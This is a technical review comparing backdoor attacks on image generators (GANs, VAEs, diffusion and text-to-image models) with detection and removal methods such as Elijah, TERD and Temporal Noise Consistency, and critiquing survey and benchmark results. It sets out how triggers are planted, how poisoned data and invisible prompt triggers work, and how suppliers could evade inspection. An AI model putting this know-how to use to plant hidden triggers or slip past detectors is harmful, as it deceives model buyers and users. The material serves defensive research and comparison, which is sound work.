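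They then trained classifiers entirely on the generated pictures. One of the three datasets was CALISA, a new collection of Canadian and US traffic signs. The table shows, for both the original sampler and the faster DDIM, what share of the victim-class pictures generated from ordinary noise carried the mark and how often the attack on the classifier then succeeded.

| Dataset and version | Original sampler: marked (%) | Original sampler: success (%) | DDIM: marked (%) | DDIM: success (%) |
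|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one-to-one | 28.5 | 90.6 | 18.0 | 69.7 |
| CIFAR-10, same-class | 8.8 | 96.5 | 10.2 | 49.2 |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-one | 15.0 | 95.0 | 11.7 | 69.4 |
| German signs, one-to-one | 22.3 | 80.3 | 21.9 | 98.5 |
| German signs, same-class | 11.5 | 28.4 | 10.9 | 17.6 |
| German signs, all-to-one | 6.2 | 98.5 | 7.8 | 79.0 |
| CALISA, one-to-one | 2.7 | 100 | 3.9 | 53.8 |
| CALISA, same-class | 11.7 | 64.4 | 13.3 | 28.6 |
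| CALISA, all-to-one | 18.4 | 86.9 | 14.8 | 96.5 |

Other classes carried the mark in at most 0.3% of pictures. A small number of marked pictures could be enough. In the one-to-one test on CALISA, there were about 27 (2.7% of 1,000) in a training set of 40,000.

Aiken and colleagues say the attacker determines how often marked pictures appear, and their experiments show that the trigger's size and timing affect this rate. But the rate varied from 2.7% to 28.5% across the results in the table, which all used the same trigger size and timing. An attacker who wanted a particular rate would have to train a model, measure the rate and adjust.

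When Aiken and colleagues put the trigger in the starting noise, its effect depended on the sampler. In the one-to-one test on CIFAR-10, the share of marked pictures rose from 18.0% to 92.2% with DDIM, but only from 28.5% to 29.7% with the original sampler. The fresh noise that the original sampler adds probably destroys the trigger before the model reaches the steps at which it learned to react. With that sampler, the backdoor produces marked pictures at nearly the same rate whether or not the trigger is present.

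The attack did not lower the classifiers' accuracy on clean images by much. The paper's text reports a loss of about 12% on CIFAR-10, but its results table shows losses of 0.8 to 4.7 points on that dataset and at most 2.2 points on the traffic signs. The generators' FIDs rose by at most 0.22 with the original sampler and at most 3.2 with DDIM.

The one-to-one version was meant to make the classifier mislabel only one class when its images carried the mark, but the classifiers also mislabelled marked images from other classes. Aiken and colleagues concede that the attack isn't yet suitable for this purpose, so the 100% on CALISA shows a strong backdoor but not a selective one. The same-class version, the only one with correct labels, was much weaker on traffic signs than the all-to-one version.

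The marked pictures are also easy to recognise. Aiken and colleagues chose magenta so that software could count the squares. They say subtler marks would be possible but did not test any. Even at the lowest rate of 2.7%, a user looking through 50 pictures of the victim class would have about a 75% chance of seeing at least one magenta square.

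## What detection tests show about stealth

A backdoored GAN can generate digits indistinguishable from a clean GAN's, but a search through its possible inputs may still find the attacker's target. Conversely, a test of the starting noise would not detect Aiken and colleagues' attack, although its magenta squares are easy to see.

### Outputs and weights of GANs and VAEs

Rawat and colleagues assume a defender who has the complete model but does not know the trigger. The defender's simplest method is to generate many images and check them. To test this, the researchers drew one million noise vectors for each model and recorded how close the nearest output came to the devil's face.

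Optimisation leaves less to chance. The defender starts from a random noise vector z, calculates how a small change in each of its values would affect the output, and adjusts z repeatedly to reduce

‖G*(z) − x_target‖².

Here G* is the suspect generator and x_target is the image the defender is searching for. Rawat and colleagues ran this search from five random starting points. For each method, the table gives the smallest squared distance to the devil's face, summed over all pixel values.

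| Attack | MNIST GAN: random | MNIST GAN: search | MNIST VAE: random | MNIST VAE: search | CIFAR-10 GAN: random | CIFAR-10 GAN: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,820.4 | 820.6 | 1,756.9 | 961.1 | 1,078.2 | 263.2 |
| BAAAN | 1,824.3 | 0.081 | – | – | 337.3 | 0.218 |
| TrAIL | 882.0 | 0.098 | 1,792.2 | 0.373 | 857.1 | 0.511 |
| ReD | 1,814.1 | 0.002 | 1,760.0 | 0.027 | 1,069.1 | 0.002 |
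| ReX | 1,814.1 | 815.5 | 1,756.9 | 0.024 | 1,078.2 | 362.5 |

None of the million random outputs resembled the devil's face under any attack. In most cases, the nearest output was about as far from the target as a clean model's nearest output. The clearest exceptions are TrAIL on MNIST and BAAAN on CIFAR-10, where the distance fell by half or more. In those cases, some of the target may have leaked into the ordinary outputs, as Proposition 2 allows. But a defender would need a clean model for comparison to notice the drop.

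The optimised search recovered the target almost exactly from BAAAN, TrAIL and ReD on every model tested. It failed against ReX on both GANs, and on CIFAR-10 it ended further from the devil's face than it did with a clean generator. On the VAE, it recovered ReX's target as accurately as ReD's.

Rawat and colleagues suspect that the search has almost no gradient to follow because ReX separates old units from new ones, and that the search is easier on the VAE because that model is much smaller. A modified search for noise that activates the added units worked better on the GANs, but a defender would have to know which units the attacker had added. The table gives the defender's worst result among the triggers tested, so the ordinary search may have succeeded against ReX with some of them.

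All these figures assume that the defender knows the target image. A buyer worried about a particular picture could search for it, but few would think to look for a devil's face. Rawat and colleagues suggest looking instead for outputs far from the training images or from the model's typical outputs. The distances in the table don't measure how well that would work.

Inspecting the weights requires no guess about the target. Rawat and colleagues list several warning signs, including parallel computation paths, blocks of zeros, unusually many parameters and very large bias values. A trigger far outside the ordinary noise may require such large biases. ReX leaves blocks of zeros because its old and new units don't connect in the middle layers. On the small GANs, inspecting the weights could therefore reveal ReX, the attack that the search missed. ReD keeps the original architecture and leaves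 no such pattern, but the search finds its target.

The attack on StyleGAN is an exception, because the weights in its replacement layer look normal. Rawat and colleagues consider an optimised search the only way to detect that backdoor, but this is true only if the defender can't compare the model with the official StyleGAN.

A supplier can prevent both kinds of inspection by offering the model only as an online service. The supplier could then send triggered inputs to a second generator, and examining ordinary outputs, however many, would not reveal the second generator.

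Rawat and colleagues also tried pruning, which removes the least active units, on one layer of the MNIST GANs. With half of the activations gone, the triggers for the TrAIL, ReD and ReX backdoors no longer produced the devil's face, and ordinary digits changed little, but BAAAN's backdoor survived. Pruning can disable a backdoor that nobody has found, but the defender can't check whether it worked without knowing the trigger or the target.

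### Recovering a trigger from a diffusion model

Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that would activate a backdoor. For each label, a defender can search for the smallest pattern that makes a classifier assign that label to clean images. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the classifier probably has a backdoor. A diffusion model has no labels, and the defender doesn't know the target image, so *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) searches for a pattern that shifts the network's noise prediction.

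With ordinary noise, the network's predictions average about zero. BadDiffusion trains the network to add roughly half the trigger to its prediction at the start of generation. Elijah looks for a pattern τ that has this effect, by minimising

‖E[M(ε + τ, T)] − λτ‖,

where M is the network's prediction at the first generation step, T, the average is over ordinary noise ε, and λ is 0.5. The search uses no training images.

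Elijah then generates 16 images from noise containing τ and computes two measures. The average distance between pairs of images is small if the model keeps returning the same target, and total variation is high if the images are noisy. A clean model given an unfamiliar pattern tends to produce poor and varied images, so low values suggest a backdoor.

An and colleagues tested 151 clean models and 296 with backdoors from BadDiffusion, TrojDiff or VillanDiffusion. They trained a detector on clean models and models with other attacks, then applied it to the attack they had left out, with 98% to 100% accuracy. They also tried thresholds based only on clean models, set to flag 5% of them, and accuracy was 92% to 100% using the distance between images and 96% to 100% using total variation.

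The recovered pattern, τ, usually differed from the attacker's, but it still helped remove the backdoor. To do this, An and colleagues retrained each network to respond to noise containing τ the way a frozen copy responded to ordinary noise, while keeping the normal training loss. This reduced the attack success rate by at least 96% on average in every group of models. Fine-tuning on 10% of the clean data without the recovered pattern left a BadDiffusion backdoor working almost every time.

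The method of *TERD* avoids having to guess how much of the trigger appears in the prediction. If two noise samples contain the same trigger r, the network's errors on them should contain the same multiple of r. Subtracting one error from the other removes it:

‖(F(x₁) − ε₁) − (F(x₂) − ε₂)‖ − λ‖r‖.

F is the network's prediction, x₁ and x₂ are the triggered inputs, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the noise in them. The last term, in which λ is now a small weight, stops the search from settling on a pattern of zeros. The search begins with random noise in place of the unknown target, then refines the pattern using images that the model generates in ten steps.

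Elijah's value of 0.5 fits BadDiffusion almost exactly, because the formula *TERD* gives for that attack comes to about 0.5 at the last noising step. *TERD* nevertheless describes 0.5 as a compromise between 1 for BadDiffusion and 0 for TrojDiff. The value is wrong for TrojDiff, whose network predicts plain noise, and for the version of VillanDiffusion made for deterministic samplers.

TERD decides whether a model has a backdoor by measuring how far noise containing the recovered pattern would differ from ordinary noise. When the noise keeps its full strength, the Kullback–Leibler divergence for each noise value is r_i²/2, where r_i is the recovered pattern's value at that position. A high average divergence suggests a trigger spread over the whole image, and a high variance suggests a patch.

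*TERD* also reports a rerun of Elijah on CIFAR-10 models. The paper counts a clean model that passes detection as a true positive, so the table restates its rates as backdoored models caught and clean models wrongly flagged. All figures are percentages for detectors trained on example models.

| Attack | Elijah, original test: accuracy | Elijah, rerun: caught | Elijah, rerun: false alarms | TERD: caught | TERD: false alarms |
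|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 100 | 51.7 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| TrojDiff | 98.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| VillanDiffusion | 100 | 62.3 | 97.0 | 100 | 0 |

In the rerun, Elijah flagged every model in the TrojDiff test, clean or not, and nearly every clean model in the VillanDiffusion test. One likely reason is that the rerun apparently trained Elijah on 5 clean models and 50 backdoored with BadDiffusion's grey box and hat, whereas An and colleagues used a wide range of both. TrojDiff can also target a whole class of pictures, and the outputs then vary, which makes the distance between them less useful for detection. Each team had an interest in its own method, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence than either set of results.

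TERD's perfect scores come from 100 clean models and 120 backdoored ones for each attack. Samples of that size could show no errors even if the true rate were about 3% for false alarms or 2.5% for misses. The scores held for larger face models, and the search took 11 to 25 minutes on one GPU. TERD began to miss some backdoors when their triggers were made much weaker, but those backdoors also damaged ordinary outputs.

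### Testing the starting noise

TERD also checks individual noise samples before generation. It rejects a sample x if x is more probable as triggered noise than as ordinary noise. For full-strength noise and a recovered pattern r̂, this means rejecting x when

r̂ · x > ‖r̂‖² / 2.

If r̂ is exactly the trigger r, both error rates are Φ(−‖r‖/2), the same as the minimum error for the backdoor. A network that responds reliably to the trigger must be able to distinguish the two kinds of noise, so a defender who recovers the trigger can distinguish them too, even if the trigger is too faint for a person to see. The test still catches most triggered samples when r̂ is an inexact copy, as long as r̂ is closer to r than a pattern of zeros is.

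The patterns TERD recovered differed from the true trigger by an average distance of 20.7 for BadDiffusion, 4.3 for TrojDiff and 30.0 for VillanDiffusion. In tests on 50,000 samples, TERD still detected all the triggered noise and raised no false alarms.

*DisDet* tests whether starting noise follows the usual distribution, without recovering the trigger first. This approach suits TrojDiff's weakened noise better than BadDiffusion's full-strength noise. Suppose a BadDiffusion-style trigger shifts all 3,072 noise values of a CIFAR-10 model by 0.2. The sum of their squares, which has a standard deviation of 78 without the trigger, rises by about 123. A test of that sum alone, set to a 5% false-alarm rate, would catch slightly less than half of the triggered samples. A test built on the known trigger would make about 1.5 errors in 100 million. The sum of squares is a crude test and a better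 one could catch more, but the comparison shows how much a defender gains from knowing the trigger.

### Text-to-image models

*TERD* excludes triggers in prompts on the grounds that cleaning the text encoder or human inspection easily defeats them. BadT2I is a counterexample because its trigger, a zero-width space, is invisible and its text encoder is already clean.

*Backdoor Sentinel* compares several detectors that examine different stages of generation. UFID needs only the finished images. It randomly changes the input, typically generates four images for each prompt, and checks whether they are unusually similar. T2IShield examines cross-attention maps, which link parts of the prompt to parts of the image. NaviT2I masks tokens in the prompt and measures how much the network's activity changes at the first denoising step.

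The paper's own method, Temporal Noise Consistency, compares the noise predictions at neighbouring steps. For a prompt c, the measure at step t is

TNC_t(c) = MSE(ε̂_t(c), ε̂_{t−1}(c)).

With an ordinary prompt, the prediction changes smoothly from one step to the next. A trigger pulls generation towards the target and can cause a sudden jump. The defender runs 500 clean prompts to find the usual mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t, then flags a prompt if at any monitored step

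TNC_t(c) > μ_t + k_t σ_t.

The multiplier k_t ranges from 2.5, at steps where ordinary predictions vary most, to 6, at steps where they are most stable. One fixed limit would work less well because each extra step adds another chance of a false alarm. For example, if the values were normally distributed and independent, a limit of three standard deviations would flag about 4% of clean prompts over 31 steps. The method needs a record of the predictions but not the model's weights, so a company could let an auditor check its model without handing it over.

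*Backdoor Sentinel* reports these accuracies, in per cent, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. T2IShield has two versions, and the table shows the version with the higher average.

| Attack | T2IShield | UFID | NaviT2I | Temporal Noise Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 50.9 | 50.9 | 91.4 | 93.8 |
| BadT2I, longer trigger | 51.1 | 58.9 | 74.5 | 91.2 |
| EvilEdit | 49.1 | 54.2 | 63.4 | 74.4 |
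| VillanDiffusion, caption trigger | 72.4 | 91.9 | 93.9 | 96.2 |
| Personalisation with DreamBooth | 59.1 | 66.7 | 52.7 | 74.9 |
| Average | 56.5 | 64.5 | 75.1 | 86.1 |

VillanDiffusion is the easiest attack for every detector to catch because its trigger replaces the whole picture with one fixed image, so UFID compares four nearly identical pictures. A BadT2I patch covers only part of the picture and the rest still varies, so UFID does little better than guessing. With DreamBooth, the largest disturbances come in the middle or late steps, and NaviT2I misses them because it checks only the first.

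Accuracy combines missed triggers with false alarms. If half of the test prompts contained a trigger, an accuracy of 74.9% means that the two error rates averaged about 25%. Triggers would be far rarer in real use. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, a detector with even a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 500 harmless prompts for every real trigger. Such a detector could pick out prompts for closer inspection, but blocking every prompt it flagged would frustrate many customers.

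The results also come from researchers comparing their own method with their reruns of rival methods. The new method needed fairly little computation, averaging about 8 denoising steps per prompt, compared with 7 for NaviT2I, 50 for T2IShield and 200 for UFID.

The detector's accuracy depends on settings that may change in use. It dropped sharply when the user's guidance strength, which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt, differed from the one used for the clean baseline. Using a baseline with the same setting restored it. On SDXL, a larger model, the detector averaged 78.5% accuracy over four attacks, compared with 68.7% for NaviT2I. Stable Diffusion 3 predicts a quantity other than noise, so the researchers had to measure changes in the half-finished image instead. Accuracy was 81.1% over two BadT2I attacks, while NaviT2I was close to chance at 51.2%.

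*Backdoor Sentinel* also uses the flagged steps to repair the model. A language model expands one flagged prompt into 100 variants, a second image model supplies normal pictures for them, and about three minutes of fine-tuning corrects the suspicious steps. Across four attacks, the average success rate fell from 84.9% to 1.5%. The average FID on ordinary prompts barely changed, from 42.9 to 42.4, but image quality worsened for three of the attacks, with FID rising by 4 to 8 points. The average stayed level because FID fell by about 20 points for DreamBooth, which had badly damaged its model to begin with.

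### What a detector assumes about the trigger

Elijah and TERD both search for a single trigger image that shifts the noise the same way every time. A stop sign, a grey box and Hello Kitty all do this, so a detector trained on one may well recognise the others, as TERD's did after training on a single pair of trigger and target. This is good evidence that detection carries over between attacks of this type, but weak evidence that it would work on a backdoor whose trigger changes with each noise sample, as in one version of *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, because there may be no single pattern to recover.

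Whether a person could recognise the trigger has much less effect on how well these programs work. A faint pattern that never changes can be easier to recover than a conspicuous one that varies. The target also affects detection. UFID and Elijah depend on triggered outputs looking alike, so they do worse when the target is a whole class or only a small part of the picture.

Later attackers report much lower detection rates, as Chen, Jiang and colleagues do for their backdoor triggered by a prompt's meaning.

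Most of these tests don't apply to a backdoor that needs no trigger when the model generates images. In Lu and colleagues' attack, for example, the generator has no trigger to recover, and a baseline made from ordinary prompts would already include the marked golf balls. A defender would have to examine the generated pictures or test the classifier trained on them.

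## Surveys and benchmarks that set the attacks side by side

Each attack or detector was tested with its own choice of models and triggers, so results from different papers are hard to compare. Surveys compare the attacks by type, and benchmarks rerun them under the same conditions. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reran nine attacks on diffusion models in this way.

### How surveys classify the attacks

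*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) surveys the few papers then available on attacks against GANs and VAEs. It lists two on poisoning, seven on evasion and six on membership inference (working out whether a given picture was in the training data). It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and knowledge, and by the part of the model under attack.

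Sun and colleagues list breaking the model as one goal of an attack and distinguish three results: poor versions of the intended images, images the attacker chose in advance, and images that don't resemble the originals. The chosen images can lie inside the ordinary data, like the digits 0 to 4 in *BAAAN*, or outside it, like Rawat and colleagues' devil's face. Jin and Li's sabotage of a federated GAN has no chosen target. Sun and colleagues define a backdoor as poisoning combined with a trigger, so that it takes effect only under certain conditions. Their "poisoning" includes changing the loss function, so a reader can't tell from the word whether the attacker needed access to more than the training data.

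Their category of evasion is easy to confuse with a backdoor. In the example they describe, Pasquini and colleagues leave a clean generator unchanged and search for a noise vector z that makes it produce an unwanted image. The search minimises

L = L_adv + λ · L_reg,

where L_adv is the distance between the output and the unwanted image, and L_reg keeps the statistics of z close to those of ordinary noise. One noise vector that gives a bad image is therefore not proof of a backdoor. A defender also has to run the same search on a clean generator, as Rawat and colleagues did.

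Truong and colleagues sort attacks on diffusion models by the part that carries the backdoor: the denoising network, the model that encodes the prompt, or a personalisation tool. These categories overlap. Truong and colleagues discuss BadT2I with attacks on the prompt encoder, although they note that it fine-tunes the denoising network. DreamBooth, a personalisation tool, also fine-tunes that network.

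They also record whether each of ten attacks changes the training data, the loss function or the noising process. All four attacks with a trigger in the noise change all three. Only three attacks change just the data: Pan and colleagues' false captions, BAGM, and a later attack aimed at copyright. In that last attack, each poisoned picture shares one feature with a protected cartoon character, such as the shape of its tail. No single picture infringes the copyright, but after fine-tuning, the model produces a near copy of the character when a prompt lists all the features.

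An attack that changes only the data may still require other access. BAGM's attacker, for example, also runs the fine-tuning and releases the resulting model. One of Truong and colleagues' entries is also doubtful. They record a changed loss function for Huang and colleagues' personalisation attack, but Lin and colleagues describe the attack as changing only the subject that the tool learns.

A survey can also make a result look more general than it is. Truong and colleagues report that TrojDiff has a success rate above 99% and raises FID by 0.20. That success rate applies to handwritten 8s with the original sampler, but the rate was between 79% and 97% for classes already in the training data. The largest rise in FID was 0.73.

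Abbasi and colleagues classify backdoors in computer vision by the stage at which the attacker plants them, the type of trigger, whether the poisoned examples are correctly labelled, how the network represents the backdoor, and the task (classification, detection, segmentation, video or multimodal models). The first two criteria also apply to generators, but the labelling criterion does not apply to a GAN trained on unlabelled images.

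According to *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety in diffusion models, defences from traditional machine learning cannot be applied directly to diffusion models, because these models generate in many steps and may take a prompt. Lin and colleagues make the same claim, but it is true only of unmodified defences. Elijah adapts the trigger search used in defences for classifiers by giving it a new objective, and Diff-Cleanse prunes neurons after such a search.

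### Yang and colleagues' table

Yang and colleagues give one merit and one drawback for each of seven attacks from 2020 to 2023. Five of the seven target classifiers.

| Attack | Target | Merit, per Yang | Drawback, per Yang | Comparison with the original work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tran | Classifier | Efficiency | Visible trigger | Trigger is visible |
| Liao and colleagues | Classifier | Invisible trigger | Cannot be used on generative models | Too strong for faint patterns in general |
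| Steganography and regularisation | Classifier | Stealth | Cannot be used on generative models | Too strong for hidden patterns in general |
| Dropout attack | Classifier | Triggerless | Cannot be used on generative models | Mostly right, since few generators use dropout |
| Salem and colleagues (*BAAAN*) | Autoencoder, GAN | Avoids detection | Visible trigger | Merit belongs to another paper; drawback fits only the autoencoder |
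| TrAIL, ReD and ReX | GAN, VAE | Invisible attack on generative models | Changes the model's structure | True only of ReX |
| GAN-made trigger (Arshad and colleagues) | Classifier | Stealth | Cannot be used on generative models | The GAN makes the trigger and is not the target |

The drawbacks are listed inconsistently. Nguyen and Tran's attack and the dropout attack both target classifiers, but only the dropout attack is faulted because it "cannot" be used on generative models. "Cannot" is also too strong for hidden patterns, since faint patterns work as triggers for networks that restore photographs and for some diffusion models.

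The *BAAAN* row mixes up two papers. In the text, Yang and colleagues credit *BAAAN* with triggers that have random patterns and locations, which make detection harder. That describes *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, an attack on classifiers by a team that included Salem, who also worked on *BAAAN*. *BAAAN* cites those dynamic triggers as earlier work. Its own triggers are a coloured square in a fixed corner for autoencoders and the value −100 for GANs, so the label "visible trigger" fits only the autoencoder attack. Rawat and colleagues' search also recovered *BAAAN*'s target almost exactly from the GANs they tested, which casts further doubt on the claim that the attack is harder to detect.

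Only one of Rawat and colleagues' three methods, ReX, adds units to the generator. TrAIL and ReD keep the ordinary architecture, although Yang and colleagues also write that all three methods require parameter changes and additions. All three produce different weights from those of a clean model, but so does Yang and colleagues' own method of training on poisoned pictures. The advantage of their method is that the attacker doesn't have to modify the training code or the finished model.

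Their comparison also has gaps. It includes no attack on a diffusion model, although it was published in September 2024 and BadDiffusion appeared in 2022. The three defences they list display an image in grey or as one of two kinds of frequency map. They compared the resulting pictures by eye and gave no detection rate.

### Nine attacks under common conditions

Lin and colleagues reran BadDiffusion, TrojDiff, VillanDiffusion, the attack from *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, Pan and colleagues' false captions, Struppek and colleagues' attack on the text encoder, BadT2I, the personalisation attack and EvilEdit. They tested noise triggers mainly on CIFAR-10 and prompt triggers on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They write all nine attacks as one loss,

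L = αL_prompt + βL_noise + γL_utility,

whose first two terms train the response to a trigger in the prompt or in the noise, and whose last term keeps ordinary outputs close to the clean model's. For an attack through the prompt alone, β is zero.

The benchmark measures how well the trigger works, how well the model behaves without it, and how much time and data the attack needs. It evaluates text-to-image models with ViT, a ready-made image classifier, and GPT-4o, a model that accepts text and images. GPT-4o lists the objects in a prompt, turns each into a yes-or-no question and answers it from the picture, so three yeses out of four give a score of 75%. A new measure, the preservation rate, uses only questions about the parts of the prompt the attacker did not want to change.

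The rerun results for noise triggers differ widely from the original ones. With a grey box as the trigger and 10% poisoning, BadDiffusion had an MSE of 0.020 and an FID of 18.2 in the rerun, where the target image was a cat. The original figures, with a hat as the target, were 0.007 and 8.8. But the poison rate had a similar effect in both. In the rerun, the MSE fell almost to zero at 30%, and the FID rose to 26.5 at 90%. The rerun also confirmed that BadDiffusion fails with DDIM, where the MSE was 0.36.

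TrojDiff's MSE was 0.07, compared with 0.00001 in Chen and colleagues' test with Mickey Mouse. It stayed at 0.07 at every poison rate from 10% to 90% and with both samplers. Lin and colleagues suggest that TrojDiff is insensitive to the poison rate because it adds examples instead of altering existing ones. But a constant mismatch between the outputs and the reference picture could also keep the error the same, so the 0.07 figure is weak evidence against Chen and colleagues' result.

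VillanDiffusion's MSE rose from 0.03 to 0.14 on three faster samplers, which Lin and colleagues describe as a notable drop in performance. This may be because they trained the model for samplers that add fresh noise but tested it with deterministic ones, a mismatch that Chou and colleagues' theory predicts will weaken the backdoor. The test therefore doesn't contradict the original claim that the attack works on fast samplers when the attacker chooses the right setting.

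In the rerun on the larger CelebA-HQ faces, BadDiffusion's MSE fell only to 0.26 with 50% poisoning, and its FID was 57.4. Chou and colleagues had reported an MSE of 0.003 and an FID of 7.4 with 20% poisoning. They trained for 100 epochs, while the rerun used 50, and Lin and colleagues agree that longer training might help.

The invisible-trigger attack performed worst of the four on CIFAR-10, with an MSE of 0.095 and an FID of 58.2. Truong and colleagues also judge it weaker than BadDiffusion, and suggest that such a trigger is harder for the network to recognise. The high FID may have another cause. When the rerun applied Elijah's removal procedure, the FID fell by 39 points but the backdoor's MSE did not change, so the backdoor evidently did not depend on the damage to ordinary images.

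For prompt triggers, the table compares the original success rates with the two judges' verdicts. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Attack and target | Original success (%) | ViT (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Preservation (%) | Time in rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues, whole prompt becomes cat | – | 95.4 | 96.8 | 5.5 | 5 min |
| BadT2I, dog becomes cat | 65.8 | 24.8 | 40.3 | 82.2 | 3.8 h |
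| Textual Inversion, dog becomes cat | 99–100 | 76.3 | 88.7 | 30.3 | 39 min |
| DreamBooth, dog becomes cat | 44–100 | 43.3 | 51.3 | 60.2 | 44 min |
| EvilEdit, dog becomes cat | – | 37.1 | 61.1 | 85.3 | 17 s |
| BadT2I, patch | 88.5–98.8 | – | 99.6 | 89.7 | 7.0 h |
| BadT2I, black-and-white photo | 75.7 | – | 91.3 | 90.7 | 8.4 h |
| Struppek and colleagues, black-and-white photo | – | – | 96.3 | 65.9 | 9 min |
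| Pan and colleagues, patch | – | – | 34.1 | 25.7 | 17.3 h |

BadT2I did worse than originally reported on objects and better on styles. This is partly because the judges differed, as Zhai and colleagues had trained their own classifiers. Training may also explain some of the difference, since the rerun used the original 8,000 steps for objects but with 4 examples per step instead of 16. Among the personalisation attacks, Textual Inversion again did better than DreamBooth, which again damaged the model, with an FID of 38.3 compared with 18.4 for Textual Inversion.

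The lowest preservation rate in the table, 5.5%, is consistent with the attack's goal. Lin and colleagues chose the version of Struppek and colleagues' attack that replaces the whole prompt with "A photo of a cat", so it is meant to discard everything else. The version that replaces one attribute would have been a fairer match for the other attacks on dogs.

The rerun results for Pan and colleagues' attack differ most from those originally reported. Pan and colleagues found an FID of about 22.9 with or without poisoning, but the rerun found 105.2. Only 19.5% of GPT-4o's answers about ordinary prompts were positive, compared with 84.5% for BadT2I's patch. Lin and colleagues point to their more complex captions and conclude that poisoning a small part of the data is less effective in practice. But a model that fails on ordinary prompts is a poor test of a backdoor, and Lin and colleagues show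 no results for a clean model trained the same way.

They also repeated some attacks on Stable Diffusion 2.0, where every success rate was lower. BadT2I's rate for replacing a dog fell from 40.3% to 8.3%, and DreamBooth's fell from 51.3% to 4.4%, while both attacks on style lost less than two points. They think the newer model is more robust, but the attacks may also have used settings that suited the older version better. Two unrelated attacks have the same pair of scores on the newer model, 67.7 and 67.09, which looks like a copying error.

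The benchmark also tests Elijah and TERD independently of their developers. TERD identified all triggered noise from BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion without a false alarm, which agrees with its original results. Elijah's removal procedure raised BadDiffusion's MSE by 0.34, enough to disable the attack, but raised VillanDiffusion's by only 0.13 and TrojDiff's by 0.04. That is much weaker than the reduction of at least 96% in An and colleagues' tests. Lin and colleagues tested only Elijah's removal step, so their results don't settle the dispute over how well it detects backdoored models.

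Their results for T2IShield on replaced objects call for more caution, because accuracy on ordinary prompts fell to zero along with the success rate of all five attacks. Either the repair destroyed the models or something went wrong in the rerun.

### The attacks of 2020 to 2023 in one table

This table collects the original papers' results on generators. It omits Jin and Li's sabotage and the federated attack by Wang, Wen and colleagues, whose abstract gives a poison rate but no measure of success or quality. Changes in FID are relative to each paper's clean model.

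| Attack | Model | Place of trigger | Who could see the trigger | Attacker's access | Released architecture | Poison rate or data | Training cost | Measure of success | Effect on ordinary quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salem and colleagues, patch | Autoencoder | Input image | Anyone who views the input | Training | Unchanged | Share of batches not reported | Full training run | MSE | MSE +0.0004 to +0.0009 |
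| Salem and colleagues, −100 | GAN | Noise | Software that checks its range | Training, noise | Unchanged | Not applicable | Full run with two discriminators | FID to target class; MSE for one image | FID about 2% better to 0.8% worse in the main tests |
| TrAIL | GAN, VAE | Noise | Nobody, if it is an ordinary draw | Training, noise or seed | Unchanged | Not applicable | Full training run | Squared distance to target | FID +0.2 to +2.1 |
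| ReD | GAN, VAE | Noise | As for TrAIL | Weights, noise or seed | Unchanged | No training data | Retraining | Squared distance to target | FID −0.6 to +0.7 |
| ReX | GAN, VAE | Noise | As for TrAIL | Weights, noise or seed | Extra units | No training data | Under 1 day for StyleGAN | Squared distance to target | FID −0.7 to +0.2; not reported for StyleGAN |
| BadDiffusion | Diffusion | Starting noise or image | Anyone who inspects it | Training, noise or image | Unchanged | About 10% | 50 epochs | MSE | FID −6 to −7 at 10%, but with unequal training |
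| TrojDiff | Diffusion | Starting noise | Anyone who inspects it | Training, noise, sampler | Unchanged | Not reported | 100,000 steps | Classifier or MSE | FID −0.9 to +0.7 |
| VillanDiffusion, noise | Diffusion | Starting noise | Anyone who inspects it | Training, noise | Unchanged | About 10% | 100 epochs | MSE | FID lower on CIFAR-10, 25–85% higher on faces |
| VillanDiffusion, caption | Text-to-image | Prompt | Readers | Training, prompt | Small added matrices | Every caption, with and without trigger | 50,000 steps | MSE, also as share below a threshold | FID slightly lower on one of two datasets |
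| Struppek and colleagues | Text-to-image | Prompt | Software; readers miss it | Text encoder, prompt | Unchanged | 6,400 captions, no pictures | 100 s | Similarity; no success rate reported | No noticeable change in FID |
| BadT2I | Text-to-image | Prompt | Software; readers miss it | Training, prompt | Unchanged | 500 pictures for objects | Under 2 h on four GPUs for a patch | Purpose-built classifiers | FID −0.2 to +0.5 |
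| Personalisation | Text-to-image | Prompt | Readers | Fine-tuning, prompt | New dictionary entry with Textual Inversion | 2 to 6 pictures | 300 or 2,000 steps | CLIP | Little with Textual Inversion, severe with DreamBooth |
| BAGM, fine-tuned versions | Text-to-image | Prompt | Readers, but the word is ordinary | Fine-tuning | Unchanged | 250 pictures per brand | Varied | CLIP and BLIP | No harm, according to its developers |
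| Pan and colleagues | Text-to-image, diffusion | Training pictures; none at generation | Anyone who views the data or outputs | Training data | Unchanged | 1–10% | Ordinary training run | Classifier on outputs | FID within 0.03 for other captions |

### Which columns allow a ranking

The architecture column is easy to compare because a released model either has extra parts or doesn't, regardless of the dataset. Whether it has extra parts matters less if the customer has no official model to compare it with.

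The attacks in the table can't be ranked by their FID scores. *BAAAN*'s GAN had an FID of 4.4 on MNIST, while ReD's had 51.5 on CIFAR-10, where the clean generator already scored 51.4. Changes in FID are a better comparison, but they still depend on the starting point. A rise of two or three points is large for a generator that started near 8 and small for one that started near 51.

The benchmark still compares FID scores from different setups. Lin and colleagues write that VillanDiffusion's caption attack sacrifices a lot of quality because its FID is 28.8, compared with 13.5 for the version with a trigger in the noise. But the first score comes from Stable Diffusion on captioned faces and the second from a small model on CIFAR-10, and neither has a clean baseline. Even on one dataset, changing the sampler moved TrojDiff's FID from 19.7 to 14.5 with the same weights.

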